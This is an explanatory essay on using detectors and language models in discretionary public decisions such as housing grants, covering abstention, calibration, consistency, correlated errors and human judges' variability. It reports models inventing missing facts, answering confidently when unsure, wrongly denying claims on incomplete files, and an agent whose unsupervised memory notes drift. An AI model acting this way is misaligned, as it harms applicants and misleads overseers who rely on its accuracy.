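Suppose the council finds a better detector. The council receives 100,000 applications a year, of which 1% are unusual. The detector catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the ordinary ones.

| | Unusual | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Sent to a caseworker | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Decided by the program | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |

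Only about 14% of the escalated cases (800 of 5,750) are unusual. The rest are false alarms, because ordinary applications are so much more common that even the small share escalated by mistake outnumbers the unusual ones.

Caseworkers now see less than 6% of the applications, so the council will be tempted to cut staff in proportion. But the cases they still see take longer on average. Suppose an ordinary case takes half an hour and an unusual one four hours. The whole caseload used to require 53,500 hours a year, or 32 minutes per case. After such a cut, caseworkers would still have 32 minutes per case, or about 3,080 hours in total. The escalated cases need 5,675 hours, nearly an hour each, so caseworkers would have little more than half the time they need. Since most alarms are false and people tend to defer to machine advice anyway, caseworkers short of time may start to pass escalated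 cases without examining them properly.

A manager who can't hire more caseworkers might make the detector less sensitive. If that halved the false alarms to 2.5% and reduced the share of unusual cases caught to 65%, the caseworkers would receive only 3,125 files. The program would then decide 350 unusual cases by itself, up from 200, but the manager's figures would show only the lighter workload.

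Finding the missed cases takes a lot of work. An auditor who reads 1,000 randomly chosen files from the 94,250 that the program decided can expect to find about two. If one belongs to the woman who fled, the auditor would have to call her to learn what the form left out. It is also unclear how many of the 1,000 unusual cases caseworkers would have noticed when they handled everything, so the 200 misses may be no worse than before.

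### Whether language models hold back when facts are missing

A language model ought to do better than a classifier here, since it can read a remark such as "I had to leave" and reply with a question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models abstain, meaning that they decline to give a definite answer or point out what is wrong with the question. Some of its more than 35,000 unanswerable questions omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much medicine to give it. Others rest on a false premise, have an unclear intent, depend on personal opinion, concern recent events, or have no known answer.

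Across 20 models, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. Their reasoning often contained doubts, but they still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct answers. Models were better at abstaining when the prompt described when to do so.

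The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but later work has found similar gaps between noticing a problem and responding to it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six models received pictures with instructions for a robot. They abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object mentioned in the instruction was missing from the picture, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Most housing files with a gap resemble the ambiguous instruction, since they still permit a plausible answer.

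If the reward is the problem, developers can change it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives the model a reward c for answering "I don't know" and indicates the size of c in a sentence in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is greater than c. An office could set its threshold by writing such a sentence, but the method would still depend on how well the model estimates its chance of being right.

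The test closest to casework comes from *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which used 250 questions about unemployment insurance written with Colorado's labour department. 56% of the questions left out facts needed for a decision, so the right answer was "inconclusive". The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM (Google's tool for answering questions about documents), all with access to the relevant law and official guidance.

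The four systems were right 84% to 90% of the time when they had all the facts, but when facts were missing, they deferred in only 15% of cases on average. Files that lacked one fact were the hardest to recognise as incomplete, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM caught only 7% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied the claim in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. An older automated system in Michigan, which also could not recognise insufficient evidence, falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud.

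Afane and colleagues then told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical facts were missing and to check each legal requirement:

| System | Right on complete cases | Right on incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, standard prompt | 90% | 15% |
| Gemini 3, detailed instructions | 88% | 65% |
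| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| Checklist method | 89% | 89% |

The instructions raised GPT 5.2's overall score from 54% to 80%, but only because more than half the test cases were incomplete. In an office where 10% of files lack a decisive fact, the same rates would give a score of 79.5% before the instructions and 70.2% after. The office might accept the lower score if the extra mistakes were only delays, since a needless request for information usually does less harm than a wrongful refusal.

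The checklist method mostly avoids this trade-off by splitting up the work. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the facts that the law and guidance require. A second marks each as established or not, and a third reviews the result. The system decides only if no remaining gap could change the outcome. When a single copy did all three jobs, overall accuracy dropped from 89% to 78%. Early legal expert systems had the same advantage, because they stopped when a required fact was missing.

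A checklist would help the woman who "had to leave". It would even help the woman who fled, if the guidance listed the reason for moving as something to establish, because the system would then ask every recent arrival why they moved. It would do less for the man on the boat, because nobody wrote the guidance with boats in mind. Afane and colleagues made their incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones, and they point out that real files are messier, with conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed.

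### Asking for the right fact

Models are better at noticing that information is missing than at identifying what they need. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models wrongly judged logic problems with missing information to be complete only 0.6% of the time. But they underestimated how many facts were missing and had trouble identifying which ones they needed. *LexPilot* (2026) found a similar weakness in consultations on Chinese civil law. Models were instructed to ask a clarifying question and needed only one relevant, answerable question in two rounds to succeed, but the best model, Claude Opus 5, still failed in about 26% of consultations.

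A good questioner must also know when to stop. *When to Stop Asking* (2026), a study of medical questions, points out that few tests check whether missing information could still change the conclusion. If the housing applicant has lived at her address for three years, the reason for her last move makes no difference, and asking about it only delays her grant.

Models can do much better when they are able to ask questions. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests how well models help people with SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, on 459 scenarios with marking criteria checked by policy experts. Conversation over several turns raised the average score from 28.2% to 52.7%, while web search alone raised it only to 32.7%. Some of the gain from conversation may have come from details that the simulated client volunteered. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%. The models did worst on procedures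 specific to a local office, recent policy changes, and questions where several rules interact, which are also areas where a caseworker would expect unusual cases.

A system that drafts better questions does not necessarily improve casework. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in Colorado in which language models drafted follow-up questions on real past unemployment claims. The drafts were substantially better than the questions in past files, and staff rated the system highly. But adjudicators who worked without it in the trial did just as well and took no longer, so the past files were a misleading baseline. Stronger models might have helped more, since the trial used open models that the department could run on its own secure system.

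### How far to trust stated confidence

An office that can't rely on a model to abstain might have it report its confidence in each answer and escalate the doubtful cases. This requires calibration, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random on four-choice questions while stating 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

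On 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, where lower is better. This was slightly better than the one human tester (0.105), but five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Some questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and the better models correctly treated these as guesses. That is encouraging, but missing information in a housing file is seldom so obvious.

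A model's calibration on one task is also a poor guide to its calibration on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated at spotting such portraits. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that the same model stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time when it had to search for evidence to answer questions. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on that task, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence tracked accuracy much better in reasoning models (a correlation of 0.94, against 0.48 for others). But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging authors' ages and found that, for five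 of them, stated confidence gave no useful sign of correctness.

Asking a model the same question several times and escalating when its answers differ can fail too. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules in which one exception overrides another. Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven scenarios, and when they ran each of these ten more times, it was wrong all 70 times. A month later, most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name was the same and no change had been announced. The researchers sell a rules-based alternative, so they have an interest in finding such failures, but an office that set its escalation threshold in March would still have needed to recheck it in April.

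The council would therefore have to measure calibration on its own cases, but few of those are unusual. If 1% of applications are unusual, finding 100 means examining about 10,000. Invented cases might fill some of the gap. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models' responses to concepts that don't exist are a reliable proxy for their responses to rare real ones, although recognising a concept is a much narrower skill than deciding a case.

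### Waymo's crash record and the closed freeway

A system can perform very well on average and still handle unusual situations badly, and Waymo's driverless cars are a recent example. Over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, the company counted 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An outside study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the cars and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The advantage varied by city, with crash rates 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

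On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, but on 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures, but that cars kept entering construction zones afterwards. An earlier recall had followed the same kind of failure (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that by the end of November Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed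 lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Human drivers are used to closed lanes, and after May they were not new to Waymo either. These incidents are therefore evidence about situations that are rare in the company's miles, and how hard they can be to fix, more than about unforeseeable ones. Given the crash figures, someone who wants to avoid injury could still reasonably prefer the Waymo.

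The housing office could face the same choice. Suppose it receives 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are unusual. A program decides 99.5% of the ordinary ones correctly and every unusual one wrongly, while caseworkers get 96% of the ordinary ones and 70% of the unusual ones right. The program is better for applicants as a whole, with 1,495 mistakes to the caseworkers' 4,260, but it fails all 1,000 people with unusual cases, and the caseworkers fail 300 of them. The council should see both the total mistakes and the mistakes on unusual cases before it chooses, and it could also look for a way to send more of the unusual cases to a caseworker.

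## Foreseeing effects and treating later cases alike

A public decision can have side effects for the applicant and change what later applicants are entitled to expect. A caseworker has to consider these effects before she decides, and so would a program that replaced her. A council that chooses between the two by counting their mistakes treats each decision as separate and overlooks these effects.

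### Three kinds of implication

Suppose the caseworker is ready to waive the residence condition for the woman who fled. The caseworker should first consider how the payment will affect the woman herself. If the grant counts as savings, for example, a lump sum could disqualify her from another benefit, and it may be better to pay in instalments.

Once the office has paid one person who fled violence, the next person who did can fairly ask for the same. A man who moved because his neighbours harassed him may argue that he is in the same position. The caseworker can disagree, but she needs a reason she would be willing to give both to him and to the first applicant.

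The caseworker's decision can also change who applies and what they write. If the office pays anyone who writes "I fled", some people will write it falsely. If it demands a police report, some people who did flee won't apply, because they never went to the police. So when the caseworker chooses a standard of proof, she has to consider other possible applicants as well as the woman in front of her.

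A single system makes it easier to learn what works. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the objections to using one algorithm for every decision of a given type, including that people can game it without deserving a better result and that it gives them too little opportunity to improve their chances honestly. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that these considerations count both for and against using a single algorithm.

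Gaming seems a particular danger with language models, because their answers can depend on wording. *Prompting from the bench* found that slight changes to a question's format could lead to very different legal conclusions. An adviser with access to the council's model could try 50 versions of a client's letter and send the one that worked, which nobody could do with a caseworker.

### Choosing between homelessness policies

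It is hard to test whether a model can foresee a policy's effects, because an office only observes what happened under the policy it chose. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) used expert opinions and a simulation in place of the unobserved outcomes. They built 170 scenarios about homelessness, each with four possible policies. Experts from Johannesburg and South Bend, Indiana, each ranked the policies in ten scenarios about their own city and ten general ones. The table shows how often two rankings put the same policy first.

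| Comparison | Local scenarios | General scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and the Johannesburg expert | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 and the South Bend expert | 60% | 60% |
| The two experts | – | 40% |

Choosing at random would give 25% agreement. GPT-4.1 agreed with one expert in 60% of scenarios, while the experts agreed with each other in 40%, but each of these two figures is based on ten scenarios, so the difference is only two scenarios.

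A model's agreement with experts also doesn't show how well it foresees a policy's effects. In one Johannesburg scenario about an open-air drug scene, the expert preferred a surge in policing. GPT-4.1 ranked this last and chose a supervised consumption site, on the grounds that it would save the most lives. It generally favoured immediate physical safety, whereas the experts more often chose policies such as skills training and peer support. Their choices don't show who was better at predicting the results.

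To help foresee the policies' effects, Le Coz and colleagues simulated two months in the lives of 80 people, using three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and a local expert disagreed. GPT-4.1's policies met the simulated people's needs somewhat better than the expert's. But another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had translated each policy into changes in the simulated people's behaviour, so the result depends on a model's guess about those effects. GPT-4.1 had also written almost all of the scenarios and options.

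A better test would be to collect forecasts in advance and score them once the outcome is known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site that settles each question by objective criteria. The site's combined forecasts have had Brier scores (lower is better) between 0.107 and 0.126 on past questions. Before changing its rules on evidence, the housing office could ask a model and its own caseworkers for the probability that claims will rise by more than 10% within six months. The office would learn little from one question, but a few dozen could show whose forecasts deserve more weight.

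### A 5% error that always affects the same people

A caseworker who gives handwritten letters too little weight affects only her own applicants. If the council's only program does the same, the council in effect has a policy against handwritten letters, although nobody adopted it. Lipsky's effective policy used to be the sum of many officials' choices, so their quirks partly cancelled out, but a single system applies the same quirks to every case.

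Suppose 100,000 people who qualify for the grant apply, and 5,000 of them live in refuges. In one version of the office, many officials decide the cases, and each wrongly refuses 5% of applicants at random. In the other, one program wrongly refuses everyone in a refuge and pays everyone else. Anyone refused can apply again, and the new application goes to a different official in the first version and to the same program in the second.

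| | Many officials | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Refuge residents refused at the first attempt | 250 | 5,000 |
| Other applicants refused at the first attempt | 4,750 | 0 |
| Still refused after a second attempt | 250 | 5,000 |
| Still refused after a third attempt | about 12 | 5,000 |

Both versions have a 5% error rate, but the program's errors all affect the same group, and trying again does not help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) likewise warns that, for people who apply to several organisations that share a model, "try another place" offers far less protection when errors are correlated.

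This comparison makes the officials look slightly better than they are, because they share managers, training and often prejudices, so their errors are never fully independent. Random errors also help people who shouldn't qualify. If each official wrongly approves 5% of strategic movers, a mover who applies three times has a 14% chance of being approved (1 − 0.95³).

A systematic error is also easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because outcomes depend directly on its ranking. Once someone finds the program's error, one change can fix it for all 5,000 people, whereas people harmed by officials' errors would have to appeal one by one.

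Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly earnings, is a real example. *Fatally upsetting the computer* (Meers) describes how its software counted two monthly salaries for some people in one assessment period and none in another, because a weekend or bank holiday had shifted their payday. The software made this mistake for anyone whose payday and assessment period lined up this way, however carefully they reported their income. Claimants challenged it, and in June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for them in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*.

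A language model's errors may cluster in unusual cases. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Models were right 88% of the time, lawyers 59% and lay people about half. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen an unusual one. They still beat every human group on these unusual deals, so the drop in accuracy is no reason to prefer people for the task. But if a council used such a model to infer what a rule's authors would have wanted, the model's mistakes would probably fall mostly on unusual applicants.

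### Whether a different model gives a second chance

The council could try to restore some independence by having a second model review appeals, but this may help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used several datasets, one of which contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong in that dataset, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

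Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found both good and bad reasons for such agreement among models. They compared ten open models before and after post-training, which turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by their skills and experience, and the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. But it made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. The share rejected by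 every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age, and varied mainly by age.

Whether correlated decisions cause more people to miss out depends on what an office is distributing. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without whether firms use one algorithm or many. The same is true of a fixed number of shelter beds, although different people may get them. They concede that their argument doesn't hold if everyone above a fixed score succeeds. The housing grant works this way, so if a second model repeats the first one's error, people go without money the council would otherwise have paid them.

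An office that wants an independent second opinion should therefore test the second model on cases the first got wrong and count how often it makes the same mistake. If it usually does, a person should hear the appeal.

### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

To treat applicants alike, a system also has to give consistent answers. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers decide who gets scarce housing first.

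The study began with ten pairs of households that earlier researchers had shown to 458 people online. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, chose which household in each pair would get transitional housing, which is longer-term and comes with support. The other household would get a place in an emergency shelter. Each model chose ten times for each pair under each of four conditions.

When the models saw only facts such as income, disability and family size, they usually made the same choice each time they were shown the same pair of households. But they followed no clear principle across pairs, sometimes favouring the household at greater risk of becoming homeless again and sometimes the one at lower risk. Members of the public had done the same. When the models saw only the risk estimates, each mostly followed one principle. GPT-3.5 gave the housing to the household at higher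 risk, and the other seven tended to favour the one at lower risk. An office that switched models could therefore reverse its priorities without anyone deciding to.

In another condition, models predicted the outcomes before choosing. This made little difference to their priorities, although a similar exercise had changed the priorities of about a third of the people. A model can evidently make a forecast without giving it much weight in the decision, so testing the forecast alone isn't enough.

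The second experiment used real questionnaires from 1,584 households. The records were confidential, so Pokharel and colleagues used two models they could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs in each group, and an algorithm combined its choices into a full ranking. The researchers did this twice per model and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

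| Group | Households | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A young person near the top of DeepSeek's first list could be almost anywhere on its second. Each run compared randomly selected pairs, which would cause some disagreement between the lists, but even in the smallest group a typical household took part in about 130 comparisons. The answers that best predicted a household's rank also changed between runs, and some of those answers were blank.

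The rankings barely matched the two official vulnerability scores used in St. Louis, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. This part of the test was somewhat unfair to the models because their prompt mentioned household need but left out the local policy of putting the most vulnerable first. A new caseworker with the same instructions might also have prioritized the households most likely to benefit.

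Pokharel and colleagues then checked how well each ranking predicted which households had received intensive help. They used AUC, the probability that a household that received help ranks above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' rankings scored between 0.51 and 0.62. The main official score reached about 0.69 for single adults but was also close to chance for families and young people. Caseworkers can only offer housing that is available, which limits how well any ranking could predict their decisions. Caseworkers' decisions also follow patterns of their own. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) found that staff at a homelessness service departed from the default policy most often on Mondays and early in the financial year.

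The models behind these rankings date from 2024 and had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The results show how an office can test consistency, but they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the rankings with a current frontier model.

A follow-up by the same group again used small models, but it improved the test. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted how often a model contradicts itself by putting household A before B, B before C, and C before A. If r is the share of all triples with such a cycle, the measure of consistency for a large group is approximately

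ζ = 1 − 4r

ζ measures how consistent a judge's pairwise comparisons are. A judge who chooses by coin flip produces a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in a quarter of triples and scores 0, while one who never contradicts himself scores 1. Across three homelessness datasets and one from emergency departments, Qwen 2.5 7B produced the most repeatable rankings but had the lowest ζ in three of the four. Averaging over many comparisons can make a ranking stable even when the comparisons contradict each other, so an office that checked only whether it got the same list twice would miss the contradictions.

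### Asking the same legal question twice

Similar instability appears when models decide who should win a legal dispute. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 US appeals on which the judges had split two to one. A model summarised the facts and both sides' arguments and changed the names. Three models then decided each case 20 times, with temperature set to zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

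When asked the same question repeatedly, Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave the same arguments.

These were hard questions by design, and judges had disagreed about them too. But two applicants with identical files should get the same answer, even if either answer would be defensible. If a model decides for the applicant 70% of the time on a given file, the probability that it treats two such applicants differently is

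2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

Taking the majority of five answers for each applicant reduces this only to 27%. (Human decision-makers also vary: in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), most judges decided similar cases the same way 60% to 80% of the time.)

An unchanged average can hide changes in individual outcomes. Posner and Saran reran their experiment on the war-crimes appeal with the same 100 seeds, which are numbers meant to make a model's random choices repeatable. GPT followed precedent about as much as before, but 24 of the 100 outcomes changed.

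Newer models seem more consistent, although nobody appears to have repeated the 500 questions with them. When *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models about contracts, Gemini 3.5 Flash's repeated answers disagreed in 6 of 90 comparisons in one setup and 9 of 90 in another. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026), six low-cost models each judged the same counselling conversations three times. Agreement between repetitions was 0.85 or higher for five of them, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

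Consistency is valuable only if the answers are acceptable. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* notes that a model also counts as consistent if it repeats the same mistake, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Simpson, Kozak and Doake's tests. The office should therefore measure correctness and consistency separately.

It could also save the first decision and apply it to every identical file. But two files are hardly ever identical, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

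### Carrying an exception forward

After the caseworker pays the woman who fled, the office can pass the exception on to a language model in at least four ways. They differ in who approves the new criterion and in how it could drift from what that person intended.

| Method | Who approves the new criterion | How it could drift |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Whoever selects and labels the training cases | The change spreads to cases nobody considered |
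| Stored precedents | Whoever admits cases to the library | Each new case resembles the last one but not the first |
| Written guidance | The official or legislature that adopts the text | A new wording or model changes how the text applies |
| Agent memory | Nobody, unless the office reviews the notes | The agent's mistakes become grounds for further mistakes |

**Retraining** causes the loop-and-a-half delay. The council may formally approve the new model, but the engineers or suppliers who choose the examples largely determine what it learns. A hundred cases of people who fled violence might teach it to excuse short stays only after violence or in general. DiSorbo and colleagues found carry-over between policies, which was welcome in their study but might not be if the other policies were meant to be strict.

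Stored precedents, as in Lu and colleagues' moderation system, make the source of an exception easier to trace, but they could also let the exception widen gradually. The office might pay a woman who fled violence, then a man who fled threats, then someone who left because of abusive neighbours, then someone whose neighbours were only noisy. Although each case resembles the one before, the last has little in common with the first. To prevent this, the office could compare new cases only with precedents that a senior official has approved, and keep the system's own decisions out of the stored set.

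Approval is clearest with **written guidance**. After the Universal Credit ruling, a minister laid secondary legislation that allowed officials to move a salary payment into a different assessment period, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary business. The minister was accountable to Parliament and had proposed the new criterion publicly.

A rule can still fail to reach the people it is meant to help. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) says the new regulations correct such cases when claimants report them, which misses anyone who doesn't notice the error. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, a tribunal set aside four unlawful decisions about another claimant with the same payday problem, two of them dated after the Court of Appeal's ruling.

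The wording of the guidance can also change a language model's verdict. Han and Kim wrote the same requirement first with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and then with an exception ("this does not apply if the client has asked for advice"). The six low-cost models changed their verdicts in 11% of cases when the rules were in English and 15% when they were in Korean. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, did so in 2% and 0% of cases, respectively. Because they used no human labels, Han and Kim could measure inconsistency but could not tell which verdict was right.

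In another 36 cases, the client only hinted that the exception applied. Between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading, depending on the model and the language. One model might therefore apply an exception for people fleeing violence to a woman who writes that she "had to leave", while another model given the same guidance might not.

**Agent memory** is the quickest method and the hardest to supervise. Suppose an agent pays the woman and saves a note that the residence condition does not apply to people who leave an unsafe home, but leaves out the evidence from the refuge. The agent later pays someone who calls a damp flat unsafe, and adds that case to the note as support. If two offices run separate copies of the agent, their notes can also diverge, and an applicant's chances will then depend on which copy reads her file.

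The office could let the agent propose such notes but require a named official to approve them before they affect another case. It could also keep a few hundred decided cases, including the woman's, and rerun them whenever anyone changes the model, the library, the guidance or the notes. The official would then read every case whose result had changed and decide whether the office had intended the change.

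## How well human officials use discretion

Requiring a named official to approve each exception protects applicants only if officials judge exceptions well. The federal judges in Klerman and Spamann's experiment followed the law in just 52% of their decisions, but they had less than an hour to decide an invented dispute, so records of real decisions are a better guide.

### Asylum judges in the same court

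Immigration judges in the United States decide whether people facing deportation qualify for asylum. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, argued that the most important moment in many of these cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the case to an official. They studied about 140,000 rulings on applicants from 15 countries. In Miami, Colombians had a nearly 90% chance of asylum before one judge and a 5% chance before another, according to Democracy Now!'s *Study: Asylum Rulings Depend on Location, Judge Background* (2007). Female judges granted asylum at a rate 44% higher than male judges did. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that the judge's previous career and whether the applicant had a lawyer also mattered.

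Comparisons between courts can mislead because some courts see more applicants from dangerous countries or have more lawyers nearby. The research centre TRAC, which analyses US government records, points out that judges in the same court are easier to compare if the court assigns cases at random. The table shows denial rates from *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, TRAC's follow-up to its 2016 report.

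| Court | Judges | Lowest denial rate | Highest denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 21 | 9.4% | 97.1% |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 29.4% | 97.5% |
| New York | 35 | 3.0% | 58.5% |
| Houston | 7 | 71.8% | 95.7% |
| Orlando | 6 | 64.3% | 78.8% |

Suppose the two San Francisco judges at the extremes see similar applicants, and the stricter one approves only people whom the more lenient one would also approve. They would still disagree about

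97.1% − 9.4% = 87.7%

of applicants. This is the minimum, since they would disagree more often if the stricter judge also approved some people whom the lenient one would refuse. San Francisco's judges averaged about 330 decisions each, so luck should move a judge's rate by only a few points. In the 2016 report, *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, the same court's gap was 82.4 points. Minnesota has a similar problem. The Star Tribune reported that one judge there had approved 60% of asylum cases over five years, and a colleague down the hall 11%.

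Close attention to individual circumstances can't explain a gap of 88 points between judges who see similar people. Still, cases may not be assigned perfectly at random, and in some of these disagreements both decisions may be permissible. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* notes that asylum is a discretionary form of relief over which judges have considerable authority.

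The approval rates don't show which judge is right, either. Two judges who each approve half of their applicants may still disagree about which ones to approve, so quotas would not ensure consistent decisions. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and a more independent appeals system rather than quotas.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail decisions allow a more direct test of accuracy. An American judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and court records later show whether the person missed a hearing or was arrested again. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In the paper's simulation, using the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

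Comparing judges with algorithms is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 100 defendants, and 15 of them miss a hearing or are rearrested. An algorithm would also have released 100 people, including 80 of the same ones, and eight of those 80 miss a hearing or are rearrested. The judge detained the other 20, so their behaviour is unknown. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 8, if none of the 20 would have missed a hearing or been rearrested, to 28, if all of them would have, so it could be much better or much worse than the judge's 15.

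Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences in leniency between judges. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, because the outcomes of those releases were known. The algorithm then chose which of these people to detain, until its release rate matched a stricter judge's. The researchers did not have to guess how anyone detained by a lenient judge would have behaved, but they had to assume that lenient and strict judges received similar defendants.

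The algorithm had an advantage over the judges because it combined the same facts in the same way each time. In the 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues reported that judges seemed to treat noise as signal. For example, a defendant's manner in court might affect a judge's decision without predicting anything.

### How the work narrows officials' attention

Lipsky attributed many poor decisions to workload. Staff who lack time and information fall back on routines that let them decide quickly. In the housing office, a caseworker with forty files on her desk might learn that recent arrivals rarely qualify, stop reading the letters attached to their forms, and so hardly use the discretion she has.

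Zacka describes a slower change, which he first felt within hours of starting as a volunteer receptionist at the anti-poverty agency. The office had just stopped seeing people without appointments, at the start of heating assistance season. A man with two screaming children swore at him. Zacka felt an urge to drop everything and help the man, then an urge to put him in his place. Instead, he stared at him blankly and said he was just doing his job. That afternoon, a case manager with a free slot invited Zacka to send her anyone he thought needed to be seen. This gave him some real discretion, and he noticed that he could hide it with the same excuse.

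Zacka calls the lasting forms of these reactions caregiving, enforcement and indifference. Officials drift into one of them because the job makes conflicting demands that they lack the resources to meet, and caring about only one demand is a relief. They may remain honest, skilled and dedicated. In Zacka's account, they can still reason soundly about moral problems, but they notice fewer of them. An enforcer reading the file of the woman who fled violence might look for signs of fraud without asking why she moved, while a caregiver might believe every applicant who sounds distressed.

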